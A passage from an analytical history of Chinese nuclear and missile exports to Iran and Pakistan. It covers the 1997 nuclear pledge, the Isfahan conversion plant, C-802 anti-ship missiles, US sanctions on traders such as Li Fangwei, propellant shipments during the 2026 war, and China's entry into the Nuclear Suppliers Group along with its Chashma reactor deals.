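In exchange, the United States could offer to activate its nuclear cooperation agreement with China. The two countries signed it on 23 July 1985, and Ronald Reagan sent it to Congress the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Congress approved it that December on condition that the president first certify several points about China's nuclear exports and its use of American technology. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added another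 condition. No American reactor could go to China until a president had met all of these conditions.

### The bargain of October 1997

Negotiations took more than two years and ended on 29 October 1997, the day Clinton met Jiang Zemin in Washington. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997), China promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, even under IAEA safeguards. It would finish two existing projects fairly soon and then stop.

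One exception was a "zero-power" reactor, a research device that runs at too low a power to produce significant plutonium. China had nearly completed it and expected to finish by the end of the year. The other was a factory for zirconium tubes, which hold the fuel in power reactors. The officials saw little danger in the factory, since Iran had no working power reactors and, they said, might never have any. One acknowledged that the tubes could also hold fuel for a research reactor, though engineers usually chose another material. The factory looked riskier in May 2003, when Iran told the IAEA that it planned a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor at Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium.

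China also dropped its plan to provide Iran with a conversion plant. The Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord* said at the time that the pledge might finally end fears that China would provide one.

China put the pledge in writing but insisted on keeping the text secret, because it did not want a document that publicly named a third country. American officials called it an "authoritative, written communication" and refused to say who had written it or to whom. Members of Congress could read it in confidence. When a reporter suggested that China could tell Iran one thing and the United States another, an official replied, "What we care about is results." But the secrecy made the results harder to judge, because outsiders could not tell whether "nuclear cooperation" included uranium mining, or sales by private companies of goods with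 both civilian and nuclear uses.

The officials offered two explanations for China's decision, while admitting that they were speculating. They thought they had persuaded Beijing that helping Iran was dangerous and that China had no interest in Iran getting the bomb. They also said that Clinton had told a senior Chinese visitor a few weeks earlier that there would be no certification without an assurance on Iran. China probably gave up less than it appeared to, because the power reactor sale had already collapsed and China had suspended or cancelled other sensitive work before the summit.

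China's gains were also limited. The agreement made it eligible for American reactors, materials and equipment, but the United States would still license each sale and could halt the trade if China broke its promises. The officials presented this as lasting leverage. They also said that China was negotiating to buy reactors from European, Canadian and Russian suppliers, which would weaken any American threat to cut it off.

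### Objections in Congress and the certification

Two days before the summit, the Republican chairmen of two Senate committees wrote to Clinton that activating the agreement would be "premature" while China continued its dangerous exports. Their letter, *Helms/Shelby Letter on U.S.-China Nuclear Agreement* (Helms and Shelby, 1997), listed missiles and chemical and biological weapons technology as well as nuclear transfers. Congressional opponents wanted to postpone any nuclear contracts for at least a year to see whether China kept its promises. They had a recent example, since in May the United States had sanctioned seven Chinese entities for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme.

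The administration answered that the law set only nuclear conditions, and that adding others would "move the goalpost" and risk losing China's concessions. A trial year would have tested the promise better than a few months of monitoring. But China had made the promise to get the certification, and might have withdrawn it if Washington had delayed.

Other critics wanted China to require full-scope safeguards from its customers. China had joined the Zangger Committee two weeks before the summit, but it refused to require these safeguards because doing so would have meant giving up its projects in Pakistan and India.

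Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998. In the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (1998), he told Congress that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any non-nuclear state acquire nuclear explosives and would not do so. He cited China's May 1996 pledge and new export rules, but did not mention Iran. China's pledge on Iran was Clinton's own political condition, but he based the legal case for certification on China's general policy.

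Clinton also certified that China was not in violation of Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, which bans nuclear exports to countries that help others acquire nuclear weapons. American officials had learned in the 1980s that China had supplied uranium to Pakistan. But the section exempts a country if the president judges that it has made sufficient progress towards ending such help, so Clinton did not have to find that China had never given any.

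The president also had to certify that China would use American technology only for peaceful purposes. As a nuclear-weapon state, China did not have to accept IAEA safeguards on what it bought. Instead, the United States relied on a right to information and to visits to the sites where China used American items. The agreement took effect in March 1998, nearly 13 years after Reagan had submitted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

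### Iran finishes the Isfahan plant

China withdrew from the uranium conversion project at Isfahan, and Iran built the plant without it. Iran told the IAEA that the contract had been for a "turn-key" plant, which the supplier would deliver ready to run. When the contract ended in 1997, Iran kept the engineering designs. NTI's *Uranium Conversion Facility (UCF)* says Iran had also received training, and Iran Watch's *Uranium Conversion Facility (UCF)* says it had received reports of equipment tests.

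Iranian officials played down the Chinese contribution. Saeidi wrote that Chinese experts had done some of the basic work and "a few of the detailed design documents", and that Iranians did the rest. Another official, quoted in AFP's *Iran Uranium Facility '70 Percent' Operational* (2004), said that Iranian scientists had built most of the equipment. The IAEA's experts examined some of the supplier's documents, found them extensive, and judged it credible that Iran was building the plant essentially from them, with help from its own experiments. Their judgement deserves more weight than Saeidi's account, because he was presenting the plant to an international audience as a national achievement.

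Iran told inspectors that it had received the blueprint in the mid-1990s, and NTI also places the transfer before the cancellation. These dates do not support a breach of China's 1997 promise, although Iran Watch's history of the programme says that China appears to have provided the blueprint "despite" it. Iran would keep what it had already learned even if China stopped sending engineers, and there is no public sign that China demanded the documents back.

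China's withdrawal probably delayed Iran by several years. Iran had stopped its own research on making hexafluoride in 1993 because it expected a foreign supplier to provide the technology, so the withdrawal left it with plans but no finished plant. Construction began in 1999, and Iran started testing the process in March 2004. By June it had made only 40 to 45 kg of hexafluoride. Regular production followed in 2005, and by 2015 the plant had made 550 tons, compared with the one ton China had shipped in 1991.

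### Doubts about Chinese companies

US intelligence at first reported that the pledge appeared to be holding, but in February 2001 George Tenet, the CIA director, dropped that statement from his report to Congress. In June 2002 John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee that he was concerned about possible dealings between China and Iran despite the pledge. Tenet testified in February 2003 that Chinese firms "may be backing away from Beijing's 1997 bilateral commitment". The CIA then reported "some interactions of concern" between Chinese and Iranian entities in the first half of that year.

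These statements do not show what, if anything, the companies sold. In April 2004 the United States imposed sanctions under a law on weapons transfers to Iran. Wolf told a House committee that most of the cases were not nuclear, but that there were nuclear concerns as well.

The Iranian opposition group that exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 made a more specific accusation, that Chinese experts were working at the Saghand mine and at a centrifuge site near Isfahan. Mining was not one of the two projects that China could finish, so Chinese work at Saghand after 1997 would be hard to reconcile with the pledge as American officials described it. The centrifuge claim is weaker, because Iran got the designs and many of the parts for its centrifuges from Khan's network, and no public evidence connects Chinese experts to the machines.

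The clearest later cases involve traders. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2007 a company in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite, tungsten, high-strength aluminium and maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in some centrifuges. In 2009 a Shanghai company ordered 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges for transfer to Iran through an agent in Taiwan. The next year the IAEA investigated reports that a company in Zhejiang had supplied French-made valves and vacuum gauges to a firm that bought equipment for Kalaye Electric. The Zhejiang company denied this, and the French manufacturer denied selling such products to China.

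Some of these goods came from Western factories and passed through China because Iran could not buy them directly. The secret text of the pledge may not have covered private sales, as distinct from the state building Iran a plant. But from December 2006 China had a duty to stop the trade whatever the pledge meant, because it was also bound by UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, which it had voted for.

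The Chinese government's own record is better. The government never revived the reactor sale or returned to Isfahan, and no public evidence shows that it began another major nuclear project in Iran in the years after the pledge. Rouhani's speech supports this. He complained that China, like Russia and Japan, opposed Iran's effort to make its own nuclear fuel, and said that Chinese agreement would have made the task easier. He was explaining Iran's difficulties to other officials and had little reason to invent Chinese opposition.

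### Arak and the attacks on Isfahan

China later returned to nuclear work in Iran with American approval. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, Iran agreed to redesign the Arak reactor to make it harder to use for producing weapons plutonium. China agreed to help with the redesign and co-led the working group on it with the United States. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and the reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

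Israel also struck Isfahan that month, damaging the conversion plant, and American cruise missiles hit the site on 22 June. At the IAEA's annual conference, China co-sponsored a draft resolution condemning the attacks, according to Iran International (2025), but Iran withdrew it before a vote. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with its nuclear programme among their targets.

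## Missile technology for Iran, from state sales to private suppliers

China's 1997 pledge largely ended its government's nuclear work in Iran, but Chinese missile supplies have continued. In the 1980s and 1990s, state companies sold Iran complete missiles and guidance equipment. Since the early 2000s, private traders have made most of the known sales, usually of the metals, graphite, electronics and chemicals that Iran needs to build its own missiles.

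### The C-802 and the word "destabilizing"

In 1987, during its war with Iraq, Iran received Chinese HY-2 anti-ship missiles, known as Silkworms, through North Korea. According to the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, Iran used them to attack Kuwait and hit an oil tanker flying the US flag.

After the war, China sold Iran two newer anti-ship missiles, the C-801 and C-802. The commander of the US Fifth Fleet disclosed the C-802 sale in January 1996, and a year later another American commander said that China had delivered 20 patrol boats, 15 of them armed with the missile. The Congressional Research Service reports that the C-802 flies just below the speed of sound and carries a 165 kg warhead 120 km. Its range and payload are far below the MTCR's thresholds, and no international agreement banned the sale.

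The C-802 transfers to Iran did fall under an American law, the Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act of 1992, which requires sanctions for helping either country acquire "destabilizing numbers and types of advanced conventional weapons", including cruise missiles. In April 1997 Robert Einhorn told the Senate that the C-802s posed "new, direct threats to deployed U.S. forces", but said the transfers so far were "not of a destabilizing number and type". The administration argued in part that anti-ship cruise missiles were not a new type of weapon in Iran because it already had Silkworms.

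This argument treated all anti-ship missiles as one type, although the C-802 skims the waves and Iran could fire it from fast boats. It also used China's earlier sales to excuse later ones. Defense Secretary William Cohen gave a better argument for Einhorn's conclusion in June 1997, when he said that American forces could defeat any weapon Iran might have. But a statement at the House International Relations Committee's *China's Military Sales to Iran* hearing asserted that the navy had no reliable defence against the C-802 and put the number sold at about 40. By 1999, US intelligence reportedly thought China had delivered perhaps 150.

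Cohen was responding to an Iranian test of Chinese C-801s fired from fighter aircraft. The next day the Senate passed a non-binding resolution urging the administration to enforce the 1992 law, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Calls for Sanctions on China* (1997). Clinton never did so, and George W. Bush's administration first used the law in July 2002, against China Shipbuilding Trading Company, apparently for helping Iran acquire destabilising numbers and types of cruise missiles. Iran had received more Chinese help by then, so the two administrations' decisions do not necessarily conflict, but the law's wording clearly left much to each administration's judgement.

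### Jiang's promise on anti-ship missiles

China also gave assurances about anti-ship missiles around the October 1997 summit, but they were apparently vague, and Cohen went to Beijing to clarify them. On 20 January 1998 he announced that Jiang Zemin had promised not to send Iran any more of these missiles, even those already under contract. He said the promise also covered technology for making them or for hitting targets over the horizon. The public learned the terms from an American official, as it had with the first M-11 pledge.

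At the time of the summit, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that the damage was already done because Iran had scores of modern anti-ship missiles. It still thought that capping the number was worthwhile. China seems to have observed the cap at first. In July 2000 Cohen said that China had kept the agreement "as far as the shipment of cruise missiles to the Iranians".

He did not say the same about technology, and the evidence on that is more damaging to China. The Congressional Research Service cites an intelligence report to Congress saying that in late 1999 China and other countries were helping Iran produce weapons, including Chinese-designed anti-ship missiles. The Washington Times reported an $11 million contract to improve another Iranian anti-ship missile. In 2002 it reported that Iran had acquired more Chinese patrol boats armed with anti-ship missiles, and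 that three Chinese companies, including CPMIEC, had helped Iran develop a ground-launched version with a range of about 500 km. The administration confirmed only that the three companies had engaged in "conventional weapons-related cooperation with Iran". If the newspaper was right about the boats, China had by 2002 broken its promise on missiles as well as technology.

### Guidance parts and machine tools

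China is known to have sold Iran only one kind of complete ballistic missile, the short-range CSS-8, an anti-aircraft missile converted to hit targets on the ground. Iran received several dozen in 1989, according to The Washington Institute. China also agreed to sell Iran the longer-range M-9 but never delivered any. Instead, it reportedly supplied materials, engineering help, test equipment and components such as gyroscopes and accelerometers, which a missile's guidance system uses to track its direction and speed.

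The CIA found that China had delivered dozens or perhaps hundreds of guidance systems and computerised machine tools to Iran between mid-1994 and mid-1995. In November 1996 the Washington Times described a CIA report on another deal, made that August, for gyroscopes, accelerometers and equipment to test them. The State Department replied the same day that it believed the Chinese were "operating within the assurances they have given us". Both accounts could be accurate, because China's specific promise of October 1994 covered only complete missiles.

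In 1997 Israeli and American intelligence sources told the Washington Times that Great Wall was providing Iran with telemetry equipment, which transmits measurements from a missile in flight. Iran wanted it to test the Shahab-3, a missile based on a North Korean design. In November 1998 an American official protested in Beijing about continuing Chinese help, including a reported new shipment of this equipment.

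The sanctions that Washington waived in November 2000 covered missile components for Iran as well as the sales to Pakistan. Two months later the Washington Times reported that NORINCO, the state arms manufacturer, had shipped Iran metals and chemicals for making missiles.

### Sanctions on companies but not the government

George W. Bush's administration relied on sanctions more than Clinton's had. In September 2003 it sanctioned NORINCO under the missile law, and this blocked satellite exports to China for two more years. But in most of its early cases over Iran it used a weaker law, the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000.

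The 2000 act requires only "credible information" that someone has sent Iran technology on a regime's control list, whether or not the goods went to a weapons programme. Unlike the missile law, it does not require a finding that the seller acted knowingly. This lower standard of proof spared Washington another eight-year argument like the one over the M-11. But the penalties covered only US government contracts, aid, arms sales and dual-use exports to the sanctioned company or person. When the administration imposed similar penalties on suppliers to Iran's chemical weapons programme, the Congressional Research Service observed that they had no economic effect, because the targets had no such dealings with the United States.

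Some suppliers came up repeatedly and became known as "serial proliferators". The United States sanctioned the trader Chen Qingchang in 1997, over chemical weapons equipment for Iran, and again in 2002. In 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department was reportedly worried that Chen had arranged the sale of a chamber useful for testing missile parts to Iran's Defense Industries Organization. The Obama administration sanctioned entities in China for weapons proliferation 18 times between 2009 and January 2015.

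Nobody can count the companies that stayed out of the trade, so repeat offenders do not prove that sanctions fail. But for the sanctioned companies, the penalty was evidently smaller than the profit. Critics objected that Washington was punishing companies and sparing the government. Under the Helms amendment, Beijing had lost satellite launches because of one company's missile sales. It lost nothing comparable when Washington barred a small trader, which had never held American contracts, from receiving them.

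According to testimony published by Iran Watch in 2021, many of these sellers have no business in the United States to lose. The testimony still defends sanctions, mainly as a warning, because American manufacturers learn from them which buyers to avoid and the sellers may lose business in third countries.

State companies also remained in the trade. In June 2006 the US Treasury sanctioned CPMIEC for selling MTCR-controlled goods to the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, which runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme. In 2017 it sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang, part of a state missile manufacturer, for selling more than $1 million worth of gyrocompasses and specialised sensors to an Iranian military electronics company. The State Department sanctioned Wuhan Sanjiang again in 2020. The companies sold components, which were far less conspicuous than the patrol boats of the 1990s.

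### Li Fangwei

The best-documented private supplier is Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, a businessman from the port of Dalian. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes him as a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. His customers included Shahid Bagheri. He sold gyroscopes, accelerometers, high-strength steel, aluminium alloy and graphite cylinders. Some kinds of graphite can withstand the heat in a rocket motor's nozzle or on the nose of a warhead re-entering the atmosphere.

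The US Treasury blacklisted Li's company LIMMT in 2006 and Li himself in 2009, cutting them off from business in the United States. On the day the Treasury blacklisted Li, New York prosecutors charged him with 118 counts of misusing the city's banks. The State Department sanctioned him twelve times between 2010 and May 2019, according to the testimony published by Iran Watch.

Li kept trading through front companies. In April 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced federal charges alleging that these companies had carried out more than 165 transactions in US dollars since 2006, worth over $8.5 million. The transactions averaged about $52,000, too little to stand out in a bank's records. But many of the front companies gave LIMMT's address or one very close to it, so Chinese investigators could have found them fairly easily.

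American police could not arrest Li in China, but prosecutors could seize some of the money. Chinese banks keep accounts at American banks to handle dollar payments. If a suspect has forfeitable money in a bank abroad, US law allows the government to take the same amount from that bank's American account. Prosecutors seized about $6.9 million this way, without accusing the banks of wrongdoing. Unlike blacklisting a front company, the seizures gave the banks a reason to be wary of customers like Li.

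The United States also blacklisted eight more of Li's front companies, restricted exports to nine of his suppliers, and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014) called the reward unprecedented in American efforts to stop an individual from supplying such weapons programmes.

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, told Reuters (2014) that China "resolutely" opposed using American domestic law to sanction Chinese companies and individuals, and that the charges would harm cooperation against proliferation. He also said that China would "seriously deal" with violations of its export controls, but for years there was no sign that it had done so in this case. Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to show that Li was still active in China and that he, his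 family and associates were still exporting dual-use goods to Iran. In 2019 the State Department concluded that his supplies had increased the accuracy, lethality and range of Iran's missiles.

China may have arrested Li that year. Krzyzaniak summarises circumstantial evidence from a German documentary released in 2023. Li's older brother told undercover journalists that he could not reach him, and a neighbour in Dalian said Li was in jail. Someone added his imprisonment to the Chinese-language Wikipedia, but the edit disappeared after about half an hour. American officials who had often talked about Li stopped doing so. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* says a secret deal between China and the United States is likely. Neither government has confirmed one. Even if Li is in prison, the charge could be unrelated to Iran.

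Li's business carried on without him. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed charges against an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, for supplying Iran with fine-grained graphite from March 2019 to September 2022. Qiao allegedly worked for Sinotech Dalian, a graphite manufacturer in Li's network that the United States had sanctioned in 2014. The film crew found its factory open, rusty and apparently deserted in August 2021. But a satellite image from that October shows a truck beside the warehouse, and Chinese company records still listed at least eight employees in 2023. Li's younger brother, who owns 76 per cent of the company, reportedly said that the factory was running. If Beijing did punish Li, it left Sinotech Dalian in place despite the public American sanctions.

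The United States had more success with Sihai Cheng, another Chinese trader, who sold Iran parts for uranium enrichment from 2005 to 2012. British police arrested him in London in 2014, and an American court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. China took no action against Cheng or his partners.

### Propellant shipments and the return of UN sanctions

Iran's demand for Chinese chemicals grew as it built more solid-fuel missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Chinese supplier tried to send Shahid Bagheri a large quantity of solid-fuel ingredients in early 2007, and Singapore intercepted the container with help from US intelligence. The UN Security Council, with China voting in favor, had just adopted Resolution 1737, which required all states to prevent transfers that could help Iran develop delivery systems for nuclear weapons.

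The chemical that matters most in recent cases is sodium perchlorate, which factories convert into ammonium perchlorate, the ingredient that supplies the oxygen to burn solid rocket fuel. The conversion wastes little. Suppose that ammonium perchlorate makes up 70 per cent of the propellant and that each missile carries 5 tons of propellant. Allowing for the different molecular weights, 100 tons of sodium perchlorate would yield:

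100 t × (117.5 / 122.4) ≈ 96 t of ammonium perchlorate

96 t / 0.70 ≈ 137 t of propellant, or enough for about 27 missiles

Production losses would lower the actual output, but a single cargo ship could still carry enough for many missiles.

Iran Watch (2026) describes the MVM partnership, a procurement network that has bought hundreds of tons of propellant ingredients, including sodium perchlorate, from China since 2023. One of its three leaders is a German citizen, and one of its companies is in the United Arab Emirates. Repeated Chinese shipments of such ingredients helped Iran rebuild its missile stocks after its war with Israel in June 2025.

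The United States had already imposed three rounds of sanctions that spring on suppliers in China:

| Date in 2025 | US department | Targets in China | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | State | Six entities | Involvement in procuring key components for Iran's missile programme |
| 29 April | Treasury | Five entities | Part of a network buying propellant ingredients for the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's missiles |
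| 14 May | Treasury | Six entities and four people | Helping Iran to produce critical missile materials itself |

The May sanctions concerned carbon fibre, a strong, light material for missile parts, according to *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026). If Iran learns to make its own, controls on Chinese exports of the fibre will matter much less, just as Iran no longer needed Chinese uranium gas once it had the Isfahan plant. In November the Treasury also sanctioned the MVM network.

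China has long said that it enforces UN sanctions but not those that the United States imposes alone. This position is consistent in principle, since China voted for the UN sanctions and had no say in the American ones, but it does not excuse China's inaction over Li. The American indictment alleged that he had sold Iran goods whose transfer the UN had banned, and he allegedly traded with subsidiaries of Iranian organisations that were themselves under UN sanctions. American officials gave China information on suspect companies. In December 2010 Under Secretary of State William Burns told Congress that China had acted on some of it but that its record was "mixed".

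The 2015 nuclear agreement replaced the earlier UN resolutions with temporary limits. The limits on missile supplies expired in October 2023, so China had a stronger legal defence for the shipments of early 2025. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the agreement to bring back the old sanctions, including Resolution 1737. China and Russia maintain that the procedure was invalid. China can therefore say it obeys UN sanctions without recognising the ones that would require it to stop these exports.

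### Supplies during the 2026 war

The American and Israeli bombing that began in February 2026 also hit Iran's missile factories. Between the start of the war and early April, four ships believed to be carrying sodium perchlorate from China docked in Iran, and a fifth was offshore, according to a Telegraph report summarised by Iran Watch. All five belonged to Iran's state shipping company and had sailed from Gaolan, a port in Zhuhai with some of China's largest chemical storage terminals. Most had switched off their tracking signals for part of the voyage, and two had falsely given Vietnam as their destination.

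Nobody has publicly confirmed what the ships carried. The *Yinhe* affair is a reason for caution, and Iranian ships had other reasons to hide in wartime. But the *Yinhe* was a single voyage, while these voyages fit a pattern of earlier purchases, and Iran urgently needed the chemical.

The evidence for shipments by air is more direct. The Wall Street Journal counted about 1,300 air shipments from China to Iran's Defense Ministry in Iranian customs data for the first half of 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. The shipments contained satellite navigation devices, electric motors, aircraft engine parts and other dual-use goods. Some entries described the goods as defence imports, which are exempt from Iranian tariffs. Iranian officials had no obvious reason to invent such entries.

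Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under US sanctions, flew to Tehran from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou four times a week in early March and about 27 times a week by late April. The records do not show whether Chinese officials approved the cargo, but it left through major airports where China could have inspected it. The US naval blockade of Iran, which began on 13 April, could not stop these flights.

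Claims that China has resumed selling Iran complete missiles are less certain. International Business Times' *China Sent Iran Shoulder-Fired Missiles by Land After Xi Denied It to Trump* (2026) reports that Beijing arranged to deliver up to 400 shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles through Pakistan, despite Xi Jinping's personal assurance to Donald Trump. American sanctions notices support only part of this. In June the U.S. Department of the Treasury said that an Iranian government body had "sought to purchase" such missiles from China, but did not say that it had received any. The defence website 19FortyFive reports that Iran has also negotiated for Chinese missiles, possibly including the CM-302 anti-ship cruise missile. Delivering the CM-302 would contradict the promise that Cohen said Jiang made in 1998.

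In April 2026 the State Department reported that "entities in China" were Iran's primary source for a range of equipment, goods and technology used in its ballistic missile programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. In that finding, the department did not accuse the Chinese government of making the sales. A department official had made a similar assessment in 2014, before twelve more years of sanctions, calling China's economy the "primary source of supply" for programmes in Iran and North Korea.

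China responded to reports of wartime supplies by saying it followed international rules, strictly controlled dual-use exports and rejected unilateral American sanctions on trade with Iran. It accused its critics of trying to "smear" it by linking it to the conflict. Strict controls are hard to reconcile with 1,300 shipments to the defence ministry of a country at war, unless China classed the goods as ordinary electronics and did not consider who was buying them.

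In November 2026 a Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month, about half its pre-war rate, Croucher reports. If all 50 carried 5 tons of solid fuel each, Iran would need about 180 tons of sodium perchlorate a month. Iran was still using parts and materials stockpiled before the war, but once those run out, its output will depend on what it can buy abroad.

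## Membership of the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the reactors sold to Pakistan

China restrained its nuclear exports more than its missile exports, and it joined both groups that set the rules for nuclear trade, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Since joining the NSG in 2004, it has agreed to build five more power reactors in Pakistan. The United States considers these reactor deals contrary to the NSG's rules. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but the dispute arises because Pakistan also has nuclear plants that inspectors cannot enter.

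### Why China chose the Zangger Committee first

In 1995 the United States asked China to join one of the two groups, as a step towards activating their 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, explained why China chose the Zangger Committee at a May 2004 hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). When the United States made its request, China was building Pakistan's first large power reactor, at Chashma in Punjab. The Zangger Committee requires safeguards only on what the supplier provides, but the NSG requires full-scope safeguards, which Pakistan refused. If China had joined the NSG, it could have finished Chashma-1 but would have had to give up later sales.

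The NSG first approached China in 1993, without success. *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, a 2013 analysis from the Indian think tank IDSA, quotes reports by the group's chairmen to its members. In 1996 one of them, Ambassador Pasi Patokallio, reported that China had told him "in no uncertain terms" that it would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

According to the US State Department's *China's Nuclear and Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998), China's export rules of September 1997 used a control list substantively identical to the NSG's. On 16 October that year, China joined the Zangger Committee, its first multilateral export control regime. Ambassador Li Changhe told the other members that buyers of Chinese nuclear exports had to use them peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards and get China's consent before passing them on. He said that Chinese officials could also refuse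 to license an unlisted item if they suspected it would contribute to proliferation. China had accepted most of what the NSG required, but not the condition that buyers place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, which would have meant losing Pakistan as a customer.

China's position then began to shift. In 2000 it told the NSG's chairman that its policy already complied with the guidelines, including full-scope safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the reactor it had just built at Chashma. A year later Ambassador Sha said more candidly that requiring full-scope safeguards could affect existing and possible future cooperation with Pakistan. In 2002 Chinese officials asked how the NSG treated contracts signed before a country joined. The chairman explained the group's "grandfather clause", which exempts earlier deals, but warned that members disagreed about how to apply it in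 particular cases. Chinese officials in Vienna asked about the clause again in autumn 2003. Wolf took these questions as a sign that China was serious about joining. They also suggest that it was looking for a way to join without ending its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan.

### The admission of 2004

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. According to IDSA, every other new member had written to the IAEA to adhere to the guidelines before applying. China's letter, which the IAEA published as *INFCIRC/627* (2004), promised that China would follow them "once admitted". IDSA treats this wording as proof of China's bargaining strength, since the group had been courting China for a decade. The wording also had a practical use, because the grandfather clause exempts agreements that a country makes before it adheres. If China had adhered in January, a contract signed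 that spring would have been exempt only if an earlier agreement covered it.

China signed the contract for a second reactor, Chashma-2, on 5 May, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Pass on U.S. Proposals* dates the deal a day earlier. The NSG was due to consider China's application about three weeks later.

The House committee questioned Wolf on 18 May. Its chairman, Henry Hyde, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, thought membership might be a useful test of China's conduct, but feared that China would later justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted China to state in writing exactly what the Pakistan contract covered before the group admitted it.

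Another Democrat, Gary Ackerman, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and did not know of any American request for it. The administration had asked China for full information on any foreign projects China wanted to exempt, but Wolf did not know of a reply. When he said that the contract might be commercially sensitive, Ackerman answered that a country might show its contract if admission required it.

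Wolf said that Washington would prefer no country to supply Pakistan, but that Chashma-2 would be under safeguards and the NSG had always let new members complete earlier deals. He argued that if China joined, its officials would hear regularly from some 40 other governments instead of mainly from the United States. He admitted that China still enforced its missile and chemical controls poorly, but thought that making membership depend on those controls would end cooperation on nuclear exports without improving them. Boese reports in *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* that Ackerman remained unconvinced.

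Khan's smuggling network had been exposed a few months earlier, and Ackerman also thought that China should have to press Pakistan to tighten its own export controls. Wolf replied that Ackerman was overestimating the leverage membership gave. Wolf was probably right about so large a demand, because the United States had been urging China to join since 1995, but a written list of exempt projects was a much smaller request.

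The NSG's members met in Göteborg, Sweden, on 27 and 28 May and accepted China along with Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. China became a full member on 10 June. Wolf had told the committee that the other members would probably have admitted China even if the United States had stayed neutral. But admission required consensus, so the United States could have blocked China's entry until it received the list. It lost that power once China was a member.

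### What China told the other members

China seems to have given the group some account of its commitments. The most detailed public reports are by Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2010) reports that China said its existing agreement with Pakistan allowed it to export Chashma-2, some small research reactors and the fuel for these units. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) cites people present in 2004 who recalled China adding that it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond the first two at Chashma.

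American officials later took the same position. When China offered Pakistan more reactors, a State Department official told the Washington Free Beacon that the reactors went beyond the cooperation "grandfathered" in 2004 (*China's Nuke Sales a Go*).

According to the Indian analysis, it is very unlikely that China, after worrying for years about its future trade with Pakistan, would have agreed to end it. Both accounts could be true, because a government can list its current commitments and say that it plans no others without promising never to make any. Premier Zhao Ziyang's 1984 White House toast had also left China's future conduct unclear. Without a public text of what China said in 2004, outsiders cannot tell whether it made a binding commitment or only described its plans. Lantos had asked for a written list to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

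### Chashma-3 and Chashma-4

In April 2005, ten months after China joined the NSG, Pakistani officials announced that China would supply two more reactors of about 300 megawatts each. The Congressional Research Service dates the construction agreement to October 2008. In February 2010 China tentatively agreed to finance the work, and the American Foreign Policy Council puts China's share at 80 per cent of the $1.9 billion cost. The deal was known mainly from Pakistani officials until that spring, when Hibbs visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing and found the two reactors on a display of projects planned by a subsidiary of CNNC, the state nuclear company.

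According to Hibbs, China could ask the NSG for an exemption, claim that an agreement from before 2004 covered the reactors, or ignore the guidelines, which are voluntary. The United States wanted China to ask. In May 2010 Robert Blake, an assistant secretary of state, said in Beijing that the sale would require an exemption. But in July Vann Van Diepen, the State Department's acting head of nonproliferation, told a House subcommittee that the administration had decided to vote against one, so China had no reason to apply.

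The NSG held its annual meeting in Christchurch, New Zealand, that June, between these two statements. Several members, including the United States, asked China to explain its plans. According to Hibbs, Chinese officials said only that all current and future exports would follow the guidelines, which many attendees took as a hint that China considered the reactors exempt. The other 45 members could not agree on a response. Some did not even want China to request an exemption, because they feared a long argument over weakening the rules, Chinese pressure on individual governments, and a Chinese threat to leave the group if the request failed.

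On 21 September 2010 China's foreign ministry said that the reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement between the two countries. Chinese diplomats gave the same answer at the NSG's next meeting, in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in June 2011. One diplomat told Reuters that the Chinese felt they did not need to go any further (*West queries China over Pakistan nuclear ties*, 2011). The diplomat thought the group might let the two reactors pass if China declared that they were the last it would treat as exempt.

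The United States objected clearly but mildly. When Barack Obama met President Hu Jintao in April 2010, official briefings did not mention any discussion of the reactors. In March 2011 Blake said that more reactors would be "inconsistent" with China's obligations to the NSG, but expressed support for Pakistan's efforts to meet its energy needs.

### The exemption for India

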